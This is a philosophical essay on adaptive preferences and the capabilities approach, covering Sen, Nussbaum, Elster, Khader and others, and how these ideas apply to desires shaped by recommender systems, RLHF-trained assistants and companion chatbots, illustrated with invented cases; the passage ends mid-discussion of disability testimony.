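# Adaptive Preferences and the Capabilities Approach as a Guard Against AI-Shaped Desire

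## Why wants can mislead, and what capabilities measure instead

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because it fits the options or conditions they face. People who have never had clean water may not ask for it, and people who expect low pay may not resent it. According to the preference satisfaction view, a person's life goes better the more they get what they prefer. Critics of this view hold that some adaptive preferences are poor guides to a person's good. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach partly to address this problem. They judge how people are doing by what those people are able to do and be. They wrote about poverty and the position of women, and drew many of their examples from India. Others have since extended the worry to AI-shaped desires, which are desires a person would not have, or would have less strongly,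 without an AI system's influence.

### A health survey, a marriage and a brick kiln

One of Sen's main pieces of evidence is a survey from 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, in which researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people near Calcutta, including widows and widowers, about their health. Nussbaum, who retells the case from Sen in *Women and Human Development* (2000), reports that 45.6% of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen regards as the more subjective label. Yet widows tend to be particularly deprived in health and nutrition. Sen argues that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction with it, and that judging a policy by adding up satisfaction gives this distortion official standing.

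Lal and Seal (1949), in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, probably published the original findings, since the institute and the year match. The percentages above come from Nussbaum, who cites them second-hand. They are also weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Nussbaum compares the widows' answers with what is generally true of Indian widows, not with medical examinations of the women who answered. Some of the gap may come from the widowers, because, as she adds, people who are used to being cared for can feel unusually discontented once their carer is gone. A widow who tells an official that she is well may also know that she is not. In the same chapter, Nussbaum remarks that women in oppressive surroundings often say one thing in the presence of oppression and another to people they trust. The figure of 2.5% could therefore reflect adapted expectations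 or careful speech, and we cannot tell which from the survey alone.

Nussbaum describes individual lives in more detail. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she did not see herself as having rights that her husband was violating. She eventually left, and by the time Nussbaum wrote, she was helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not think this was wrong either, and accepted it as the way things were.

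These two cases raise different problems for preference satisfaction. Vasanti wanted the violence to stop, so an official who looked only at wants could count that in her favor. He would miss that her husband was wronging her, and that she still had a claim against him even though she had decided to put up with it. Jayamma's case is harder for the official because she had no frustrated want about wages for him to count. Nussbaum describes two steps that such women may have to take: coming to see their situation as bad, and coming to see themselves as citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti had taken the first step all along, while Jayamma had taken neither.

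Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent rose as their lives improved, so an official who only counted complaints would have judged the programme a failure. Nussbaum still gives weight to the fact that the women were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. She rejects what she calls subjective welfarism, which counts all existing preferences equally, and platonism, which holds that people's desire for something has no bearing on whether it is good.

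### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort accounts of what makes a life go well, for the person living it, into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) tests this view on a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. He accepts that this person's happiness is valuable, but denies that the person is doing well, because he thinks happiness is not the only thing of value.

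Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists use a version of this called preference satisfaction, and some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have with full information and careful thought. Sen objects to all of these theories because desiring something hardly explains why a person values it, although valuing it is an excellent reason to desire it. He makes an exception for activities such as satisfying curiosity, where the desire is part of the activity.

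Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. They can therefore call Jayamma's situation bad without consulting her preferences, but they must explain what belongs on the list and why.

Pleasure and preference can disagree even about one person whose tastes never change, as Sen shows with a small example. A person consumes a bundle of goods *a* in period 1 and a bundle *b* in period 2. They rank *b* above *a* in both periods, but they get less utility out of everything in period 2. The four utilities may then stand in this order:

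U₁(b) > U₁(a) > U₂(b) > U₂(a)

The person prefers *b* to *a* at both times, so the second period, when they had *b*, is better by their preferences. But the first period is better by the satisfaction they felt, because U₁(a) is larger than U₂(b). The economist A. C. Pigou, whose definitions Sen is criticizing here, compared preferences only for an individual "whose tastes are taken as fixed". Without that condition, as when an AI system influences what people want, the comparison may have no answer, because a person can rank *b* above *a* at one time and below it at another.

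### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

Sen's alternative starts from functionings and capabilities rather than feelings or wants. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) mentions the ability to avoid escapable illness, read and write, take part in the life of the community, and appear in public without shame. He argues that illness and undernourishment are bad for a person regardless of that person's opinion.

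Sen's standard example of the difference is fasting versus starving. One person goes without food for religious or political reasons, and another because they can't get any. Both are undernourished, so they score the same on that functioning. But only the first could choose to eat, so they differ in capability. A welfare officer (or an AI system) whose target is nourishment has a reason to press food on the person who fasts. If the target is the capability to be nourished, the officer only needs to make sure the person can get food, and can then let them decide whether to eat.

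A conversion factor is a personal, social or environmental condition that determines how much capability a person gets from a resource. For example, three people might each own the same bicycle. One has a disability that prevents her from riding it, another lives where custom forbids women to cycle, and the third lives where the roads are impassable for half the year. None of them can get around as well as a healthy man with a paved road, even though they have the same resource. Similarly, giving everybody the same AI assistant does not give everybody the same capability, because a person who reads poorly or has nobody to check its answers with gets less from it.

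Capabilities do not add up to a score by themselves. Under any standard that counts several valuable things, one life ranks higher than another if it has more of at least one of them and no less of any. Sen calls this dominance. If one life has more health and the other more education, ranking them requires deciding how much each matters. Sen has been reluctant to fix a list of capabilities, while Nussbaum offers a list of ten central ones as a basis for constitutional guarantees.

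Capabilities and objective goods are similar ideas, and people who write about AI sometimes conflate them. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good must say that a hermit's life lacks something. Somebody assessing capabilities would first ask whether the hermit could have had company. This gives the capabilities approach some protection against the charge of telling people how to live. But Nussbaum (2001) concedes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that aiming at capability avoids the problem of paternalism only "to some extent", because the idea of choice in her list is itself an ideal of critical reasoning, and many people do not reason about their lives in that way.

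### How preference ratings train an assistant

The AI half of the argument begins with a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then show people pairs of the model's answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use a large number of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will favour. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

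To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two answers and β = 1, people pick an answer that is one unit better about 73% of the time, and one that is two units better about 88% of the time. Developers use the formula in reverse, inferring the utilities from how often people pick each answer. The formula has no term for how a person acquired their preferences. If someone had asked Jayamma to choose between wage offers after years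 at the kiln, her choices would have counted the same as anyone else's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word "preferentist" for a cluster of four theses that they find, in various combinations, behind most work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values):

- People act roughly so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
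- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
- To align a system with one person is to make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- To align a system with many people is to make it satisfy their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against all four views. The third matters most for adaptive preferences, because developers who hold it usually treat a person's preferences as static. The paper points out that preferences change as people learn, reflect, drift, or deliberately cultivate a taste, and cites Sen and Nussbaum to show that preferences also adapt to what is available. It then considers what an assistant should do for a person whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Here the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so advising the assistant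 to follow informed preferences does not help.

It was therefore AI researchers who extended the idea from the brick kiln to the chatbot, by analogy. Jayamma adapted to having too little, whereas people who use AI products may adapt to having a great deal, easily and at once, and it is not obvious that the same diagnosis fits. The AI case may even be worse in one respect, because the feedback can be faster and more direct. In the household feedback Sen describes, if a woman values her own wellbeing less, he expects the family's division of food and work to become less favourable to her, and her acceptance helps to keep the unequal arrangement going. This happens through custom, over years. When a company trains a system on its users' reactions, the system learns directly from a record of what they want, and the company can update it as often as it likes.

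### The argument in five premises

The case for judging AI systems by something other than people's present wants has five steps:

1. People's preferences, as their ratings, clicks and choices record them, guide what the system does.
2. The system influences those preferences.
3. Satisfying preferences can therefore reward the system for its own influence.
4. So anyone who designs or judges the system needs a standard that is at least partly independent of people's current preferences.
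5. Capabilities, or objective goods, supply such a standard.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. Suppose a video feed can offer a viewer history programmes, which she rates at 8 out of 10, or angry political clips, which she rates at 6. Three months of clips would change her taste, so that she rated clips at 9 and history at 5. If we add up her ratings month by month, a year of history totals 96 (12 × 8) and a year of clips totals 99 (3 × 6 + 9 × 9). A feed designed to maximise the year's total will therefore show her clips. Every rating she gives is sincere, and nobody at the company needs to have intended the change in her taste. The year of clips would total 72 against 96 for history by her original tastes, but 108 against 60 by her later ones.

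The result depends on the time horizon. Over six months history scores higher, 48 to 45, and the two are equal at nine months. So in this example, a system that optimises only for the next few ratings gains nothing from changing the viewer, although it might still change her by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that treating preferences as static is reasonable when people use a system briefly, but they warn that when an assistant accompanies a person for a long time, optimising for current preferences risks shifting or manipulating those preferences.

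One of the five steps is that AI systems have some influence on what people want. Hardly anyone would deny this, but people disagree about how large that influence is and how anyone could find out.

The same critics of preferentism give reason to doubt that preferences really guide the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in RLHF practice, the people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they want for themselves, and that developers use these judgments as evidence about those standards. If that is right, an assistant trained this way is already guided by something other than its users' wants, and the argument applies to it less directly. It applies more strongly to recommender systems, which designers often build to show people whatever they are most likely to engage with, and to any assistant that learns from its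 own users' reactions.

Defenders of preferences object most to the claim that we need an independent standard. They can agree that the viewer's taste for angry clips is suspect and still deny that anyone must look beyond her preferences to say why. The economist John Harsanyi, whose view Nussbaum examines at length, distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. On this view, the feed should not cater to the viewer's taste for angry clips if she would not have it under those conditions.

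Nussbaum replies that the last condition relies on values Harsanyi does not admit. Vasanti's fear and Jayamma's habituation do not seem conducive to rational choice, but ruling them out assumes that people should be free of intimidation and have a sense of their own worth. Her best example concerns videos that changed what people wanted. SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in Ahmedabad, showed poor women videos of women like themselves doing new and daring things, and the viewers gained the confidence to try such things too. Most people would call this progress, but not if the videos had taught the women to stay indoors or to believe that they were made for abuse. Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal test could separate the two cases. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the second set of videos would work by spreading falsehoods, which full information would correct. How well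 this answer works depends on whether facts can correct a belief about one's own worth.

Nussbaum also treats her list of capabilities as partly independent of what people desire. She uses desire to help work out what belongs on the list and, to a lesser extent, to justify it, because she thinks respect for people includes some respect for what they want.

A reader can accept all of this and still reject capabilities as the answer, roughly as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. They would align each system with norms that suit its social role, and have the people it affects negotiate those norms. For a general assistant, the norms are those of a good assistant, which on their account respects a person's autonomy, helps them make an informed choice, and lets their values change without manipulating them. A defender of capabilities would welcome much of this, but its authority comes from agreement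 among the people concerned, not from a prior list of goods. Nussbaum knows the objection to such lists. Feminists who challenge what women say they want are told that they are totalitarian and antidemocratic, and that nobody asked them to tell real women what is good for them. She can reply that her list is a proposal for constitutions, which citizens may argue over and amend, but a company that wrote a list into its own product would need a different reply.

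## Deciding whether an AI-shaped desire is an adaptive preference

Philosophers define adaptive preferences in several ways, and whether an AI user's desire counts as one can depend on the definition. The examples of three invented people below show where the definitions differ.

Greta moved to a new town for a job with night shifts. She wanted friends and met a few people, but she was usually awake when they were asleep. She began talking to a companion chatbot, an AI program that acts as a friend or partner. Eight months later, she turns down invitations and says she no longer wants friends, because people are tiring.

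Desmond listened only to folk music until his streaming service's recommender system began to mix in jazz. He now plays jazz most evenings and has bought tickets to a concert.

Ivo writes reports for a housing charity and used to write short stories at weekends. He started using an AI assistant for first drafts and later for everything. When he last tried to write a report without it, the work was slow and the result was poor. He now says writing was always a chore, and he doesn't want to do it unaided.

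### How the desire arose

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. For Elster, a preference is adaptive if it changed in this way, through a causal process that works "behind the back" of the person. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people know that an option is closed and deliberately shape their wants to suit, as when a hill walker with a bad knee sets out to become a keen birdwatcher.

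Elster's test therefore requires that the person gave something up because it seemed out of reach, and did so without noticing why. Nussbaum reports that he also offers a practical check, which is that if you want to do something and are free either to do it or not to, necessity cannot have shaped your want. Greta passes this check, because she is free to spend her evenings with the chatbot or accept an invitation instead. So does Desmond, who can still play folk. But Ivo resembles the fox, because he can no longer write a decent report by himself in the time he has, and he has decided that he never liked writing anyway.

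We could drop the first part of the test and ask only whether the desire changed without the person noticing. The test would then count Greta's desire as adaptive, but it would also count Desmond's taste for jazz, since he never decided to like it. Colburn (2011) objects in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that most preferences form unconsciously, including the desires for food and sleep, which nobody thinks undermine autonomy.

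Colburn's own account starts from a definition of autonomy as deciding for yourself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. To decide for yourself, you must meet two conditions:

- **Endorsement:** if you reflected on what to pursue in life, you would judge it valuable.
- **Independence:** your reflection is free from factors that limit how far you are deciding for yourself.

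Covert influence violates the second condition. An influence is covert when it can explain a person's preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. In an example Colburn borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. If a viewer finds out, she may still want it, but the explanation has to change. Either she has some other reason to want ice cream, or she disowns the desire and is left with a craving. Colburn thinks adaptive preferences always involve covert influence, because the fox could not believe the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

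A rough way to apply this is to tell people the best available explanation of their desire and see whether they can accept it. Desmond can easily accept that he likes jazz because a recommender played him some and he enjoyed it. Ivo would find it harder, since he can't go on believing that writing was always a chore once he accepts that he believes it only because he has become bad at it. Greta might or might not accept hers. Suppose the explanation is that the chatbot is never bored, busy or cross, so people have come to seem worse by comparison. She might reply that this is exactly why she prefers it, in which case nothing is covert. Or she might insist that she has outgrown company, and her indifference to friends might depend on her believing this.

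Rosa Terlazzo also defends an account based on autonomy. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), she argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. Before the move, Greta would have been dismayed to hear how she lives now, but today she is not. If Terlazzo is right, the chatbot company cannot settle whether its product is good for Greta by surveying contented users or by asking people before they sign up.

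### What the desire is for

Nussbaum doubts that we can tell from a desire's origin whether to worry about it. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Children also want to fly like birds, and short people dream of playing basketball. Most give up these wishes, without deliberate planning, when they see they can't fulfil them, and are probably better off. Elster was thinking of people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that to distinguish the serf from the would-be opera singer, Elster needs a theory of justice and of the goods people have a right to, which he does not supply.

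On Nussbaum's account, as Ingrid Robeyns summarises it in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want items on the list of central capabilities and injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. Nothing on the list conflicts with a taste for jazz. Ivo can still read and write, and the list does not require anyone to produce their own first drafts. Greta's case is more worrying, because the list includes being able to live with and care about other people. But she could turn down every invitation and still want to be able to have friends. Nussbaum would have most reason to object if Greta no longer cared whether she could have friends.

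Serene Khader combines the object of the desire with its history. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that were unfavourable to basic flourishing.
3. We do not think that a person would have formed it in favourable conditions.

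Khader also words the third condition as a prediction that the person might be persuaded to revise the preference in better circumstances. She limits her account to basic flourishing because people from different cultures agree more about the basics. She rejects accounts based on autonomy, partly because some of them would recommend morally objectionable ways of changing what people want.

Desmond and Ivo fail the first condition, since people can flourish with jazz and without writing unaided. Greta probably meets all three. A life with no friends plausibly falls short of basic flourishing, night shifts in a strange town are a bad setting for deciding about friendship, and she would probably still want friends if she had worked days.

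But suppose that Greta had worked normal hours and had old friends living nearby. The chatbot would then be the only candidate for an unfavourable condition. We could count it as one, but if our only reason is that she stopped wanting friends after using it, the second condition adds nothing to the others. We would need to find some separate fault, for example that the company designed the chatbot to discourage her from seeing other people.

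| Test | Greta (friends) | Desmond (jazz) | Ivo (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster, both parts | No, because friends are still available | No, because he gave nothing up | Yes, because he dismissed what he could no longer do well |
| Unnoticed change alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nussbaum | Yes, if she no longer cares whether she could have friends | No | No, unless he is losing the ability to express himself |
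| Khader | Probably, given her shifts and isolation | No | No, because basic flourishing does not require it |
| Colburn | Depends on whether she can accept the explanation | No | Yes |

The tests disagree because Ivo and Greta have different problems. Elster and Colburn look for self-deception or hidden causes, so they pick out Ivo, who has lost something fairly minor and is deceiving himself about it. Nussbaum and Khader look for a missing good, so they pick out Greta, who has lost something important, perhaps knowingly. Small changes to the stories would also change the verdicts. If Ivo had decided to give up writing so that he could spend more time with his children, Elster would call it character planning.

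Which test to use therefore depends on the purpose. Colburn's test is more relevant to whether a company has respected its users' judgement, while Khader's is better for finding out which users are missing something they need. Neither purpose calls for a test that counts Desmond's taste for jazz as a problem, which is a good reason to reject the test in the second row of the table.

### From too few options to more

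Greta still has all her old options, plus a chatbot, whereas the women in Nussbaum's and Sen's examples adapted to a lack of options. This is a serious objection to treating the cases as similar, at least for anybody who follows Elster. One answer is that Greta's options may shrink later, because she will get fewer invitations if her colleagues also start spending their evenings with chatbots. But this is a prediction about her town that somebody would have to check.

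AI systems also create desires, whereas the fox only loses his desire for the grapes. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helps to "induce, intensify, or narrow". Of these, only narrowing looks much like sour grapes. If a desire were adaptive because somebody or something induced it, the tastes that people pick up from schools, libraries and friends would be adaptive too.

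Writers on oppression discussed created desires long before AI. In *The Subjection of Women*, John Stuart Mill argued that men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience, and so used education to teach girls from early childhood that submission was the ideal. Nussbaum treats this as one of the most illuminating discussions of adaptive preferences. Mill describes people who instilled a desire in others and then benefited from it, which is what critics fear from companion chatbots. But he objected on grounds of liberty and equality, and did not think a desire was bad merely because someone had taught it.

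The profit motive matters in a different way. A company that sells Greta a subscription gains if she stops wanting friends, whereas nobody gains from the fox's opinion of the grapes. The company's gain gives us a reason to be suspicious and means that somebody could have acted differently, but it does not make her life any worse than if she had drifted into solitude by herself.

Personalisation is the difference with the least precedent. The brick kiln paid all its women badly, regardless of what each would have accepted, whereas an AI system can respond to each user separately. This may well help people, as it helped Desmond, but it also makes harmful adaptation harder to see. Robeyns suggests looking for adaptation in large datasets by comparing groups, such as social classes, castes, or men and women. But a recommender that nudges different people in different directions could leave every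 group's average unchanged.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, so it is unclear whether the systems have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare. If they are right, some apparent AI-shaped desires may just be habits of clicking. Desmond's concert tickets are better evidence that he likes jazz than his listening history is, because the service may have kept playing jazz regardless of whether he liked it.

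On balance, the concept of adaptive preference can be extended to AI-shaped desires under Nussbaum's and Khader's definitions, which do not require that an option was closed. Under Elster's, it can be extended only in cases like Ivo's, where someone has lost an ability by relying on the system.

### Manipulation and addiction

Some AI-shaped desires can be described more simply than as adaptive preferences. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from addiction and from desires that one person deliberately induces in another through psychological manipulation.

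Roughly, you manipulate someone when you influence them by getting around their judgement. Crisp tests for this in advertising by imagining that the advertiser states the message openly. He invents a cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertisements link it to the customer's unconscious desire for adventure. If the company simply told people with a sense of adventure to buy its make-up, they would laugh. Suppose that whenever Greta tries to log off, her chatbot says it will be lonely. If it added that its designers chose this line because guilty users stay longer, the line would probably stop working. We can call this manipulation even if Greta goes on wanting friends. By contrast, the jazz recommender could tell Desmond that people who like his folk records often like this album too, and he would be just as willing to try it.

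Addiction usually involves an inner conflict, whereas a person whose preferences have adapted is at peace with them. If Greta had deleted the app three times and reinstalled it each time, she would have a craving that she disowned, and we could learn what she wanted by asking her. But addiction can lead to adaptation. After enough failed attempts to quit, Greta might decide that she never cared much for friends, just as the fox decided that the grapes were sour.

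The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company should stop manipulating people even if they are happy with the result. Someone with an addiction may need help, such as a usage limit they can set themselves, to do what they already want to do. If Greta has adapted, there may be no bad practice to stop, and she is not asking for help. Others can improve her options, for example by changing her shifts, and Khader would have them work out with her whether anything else should change. On Colburn's account, manipulation and adaptation can both be covert influence, so someone concerned only with autonomy does not always have to decide which one has occurred.

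### Objections to the concept

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. It is often sensible to stop wanting what you can't have. He distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal, so if Ivo thinks it over and stands by his preference, there is nothing wrong with it.

The appraisal may itself be a result of adaptation. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband, who does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her own appraisal would favor obedience, but most of us would think her more autonomous if she heeded her reluctance. Eight months of conversation with a chatbot may likewise have influenced Greta's opinion of friendship. Bruckner's defenders can fairly reply that everyone's standards are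 shaped by something, and that we have to trust some of them. Colburn's condition of independence is a reasonable compromise, since it excludes only appraisals whose causes have to stay hidden.

A different objection is that people like Jayamma never adapted their preferences in the first place. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, distinguishes desires, which are felt urges, from preferences, which are dispositions to choose one thing over another after deliberation and with all the relevant information. Jayamma had stopped yearning for a better job, but she would have taken one, so she still preferred it. Baber gives Vasanti's preferences in order:

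1. A home and no beatings.
2. A home and occasional beatings.
3. No home and no beatings.

Vasanti stayed with her husband because she believed, reasonably but falsely, that her own family would not take her back. When she learned that they would, she left him. Baber concludes that she had been choosing the least bad option she believed she had, and that a preference-satisfaction account of well-being is enough to explain why she was badly off.

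For contrast, Baber describes the bank employees a robber held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance, so their preferences really had changed. Baber thinks such changes are rare and interprets survey evidence accordingly. According to World Bank figures, the share of Nigerian women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suspects that many of the women had been reporting the local code of conduct, and began to distinguish it from what is right as they learned how people live elsewhere. That is possible, but the figures would look the same if the women had changed their minds.

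Defenders of the concept can concede much of this. Khader already warns against misreading trade-offs, treating outside constraints as psychological ones, and failing to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* goes further and argues that forced trade-offs, such as marrying a man with money because you cannot feed your daughter, are not adaptive preferences. The remaining candidates are people who have a better option and don't take it. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. This doesn't prove that their preferences were adaptive, since some who left may have had good reason to expect little from staying on. Robeyns also quotes David Clark's judgement that the evidence gives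 the adaptation argument only limited support.

Greta is a harder case for Baber than Jayamma was, because she has invitations and refuses them. But she may lose a day's sleep if she goes out for an evening, so she too may be choosing the least bad option. Moving her to day shifts would test this. If she then started seeing people, Baber would say that she had preferred to have friends all along, and Khader would say that she had revised an adaptive preference. Although they would use the word "preference" differently, they would agree about the shifts. The substantive disagreement would arise if she kept refusing invitations even when she was well rested and fully understood what the chatbot had done. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good would then have reason to think her badly off, but someone who believes only in preference satisfaction would not.

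Dorsey (2018) makes the most general objection in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Dorsey takes no position on whether they are problematic. Suppose Greta has a cousin who has never wanted friends and never used a chatbot. If having no friends is bad for Greta, it seems just as bad for her cousin. If it is fine for the cousin, we need to explain why a different history makes it bad for Greta. Nussbaum's example of her childhood dreams of the opera also supports Dorsey, because it shows that adaptation can be harmless.

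*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) responds to Dorsey by arguing that the problem is a distinctive error in reasoning. This fits Ivo, who has concluded that writing is worthless because he can no longer do it well. The cousin hasn't made this mistake, and perhaps Greta hasn't either. Colburn can also explain what is wrong in Ivo's case, but only by blaming covert influence, which also occurs in subliminal advertising, and Dorsey could accept that explanation.

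Dorsey therefore seems to be right that if Greta is badly off, it is because of what her life lacks. The history of her desire is still useful evidence. Greta enjoyed having friends until recently, so she would probably enjoy having them again, but we can't infer this about her cousin. Her history may also show that the company could have prevented the change, or could still help reverse it.

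## Who may judge that another person's desire is adaptive

Greta says she no longer wants friends. Anyone who calls this an adaptive preference claims to know something about her life that she would deny. Feminist writers, and postcolonial writers who study how colonial attitudes outlast colonial rule, distrust such claims because academics and aid workers have made them so often about women in poor countries. An essay in The Philosopher gives examples, including researchers who wrote that girls in Vietnam "have little space to exercise their agency". Someone who reads that description might wonder whether such girls really choose anything.

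### Neither dupes nor prisoners

In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan describes two imaginary figures that often appear when feminists discuss women in other cultures. The prisoner of patriarchy follows restrictive customs only because others force her to, while the dupe of patriarchy follows them because she accepts everything her culture teaches about women. Narayan compares both figures with the Pirzada women of Delhi, who wear the burqa and live largely in seclusion.

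These women often complain about the burqa. It makes them faint in hot weather, they trip into drains because they can't see properly, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling, and they call themselves "frogs in a well". So they are not dupes, but many would feel uncomfortable in public without the burqa, and they care about their reputation and the approval of their elders. The burqa is also useful because a woman can tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and then go to the cinema with a friend, and he won't recognise her if he passes her in the street.

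Narayan describes such women as bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase from Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988), which compares how women cope in different patriarchal systems. A woman who bargains chooses a "bundle of elements", some of which she wants and some she doesn't, because she lacks the power to separate them. Baber describes Vasanti similarly, but Vasanti saw nothing to like in the beatings, while some Pirzada women value parts of the practice itself. An observer would have to ask one of these women whether she would give up the burqa if she could keep her reputation without it.

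Narayan therefore sets a low bar for respecting a choice, at least when the alternative is state coercion. The person must be an adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairments and has not been coerced outright. Social pressure does not disqualify her choice, even if it leaves her only one option she finds morally acceptable. Greta, Desmond and Ivo all clear this bar easily.

However, another of Narayan's observations counts against extending her argument to AI. She thinks people may be more realistic about their choices when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. A woman in a burqa knows her face is covered, but if a designer chose the chatbot's lines to keep Greta talking, she may not know it, and she can't bargain over something she hasn't noticed.

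### Women who train their own desires

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood spent two years with women in Cairo who met in mosques to teach one another scripture and pious conduct. In *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* (2006), she describes Amal, a confident and outspoken woman who used to think it would be hypocritical to act shyly when she didn't feel shy. A verse of the Quran persuaded her that shyness was a good deed, and that since she lacked it, she would have to create it. She found that acting shyly eventually makes you feel shy. Her friend Nama says the veil is similar, in that it is embarrassing at first, but in time you feel uncomfortable without it.

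Amal changed herself on purpose and can explain how she did it, though someone who met her before and after might think she had adapted to a culture that expects women to be modest. Elster would call this character planning, and on Colburn's account the influence isn't covert. None of the four women in Amal's circle came from a devout family, and some had to fight their relatives to become devout, so they hadn't simply absorbed what their parents taught them.

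Mahmood goes further than Narayan by denying that scholars may assume everyone wants to be free from subordination. She complains that studies of why Egyptian women returned to the veil cite sexual harassment on public transport or the cost of clothes but pay little attention to modesty and piety, the reasons many of the women give. Explaining the burqa mainly by trips to the cinema would be a similar mistake. Mahmood proposes that we stop treating agency as another word for resistance, since Amal also exercises agency when she trains herself to meet a norm.

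This does not tell us whether shyness is good for Amal. A wife whose husband has trained her to keep quiet has also learned to meet a norm, and we would need a further reason to treat the two women differently. Mahmood doesn't offer one, since she is trying to understand the movement rather than evaluate it. She asks critics of its patriarchal character to accept that the encounter might change their own minds, but she denies that she is asking them to stop criticising it.

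### Which desires count as informed

In *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006), Alison Jaggar considers whether Nussbaum covertly relies on her own moral authority to justify her list of capabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Nussbaum's main method is to compare ethical theories with intuitions that she holds fixed, such as that rape damages human dignity. She also consults desires, but counts only informed ones because she thinks that many actual desires are corrupt.

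Somebody has to decide which desires are informed. Suppose a hundred women read Nussbaum's list of capabilities and ten reject the item on political participation. If Nussbaum classes those ten as uninformed because they reject it, the other ninety agree unanimously, but their agreement is no evidence for the list. Jaggar objects that people with power keep the "final authority" to assess everyone else's voice. The list might contain mistakes, or omit things the excluded women would have added, and nobody using this method would find out.

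Jaggar does not reject capabilities, but she would justify them mainly through discussion among the people concerned. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* develops a proposal of this kind. The ten women have to take part in the discussion if it is to correct the list.

### Disabled people's testimony

In *Precis of The Minority Body*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability does not, by itself, make a person's life better or worse. She calls this the mere-difference view. She accepts that a disability can be bad for a particular person, and that some things about disability would be harmful even in a much more inclusive society. The view draws support from disabled people who say they value being disabled. Opponents reply that these people have adapted to a bad situation, so their testimony is unreliable.

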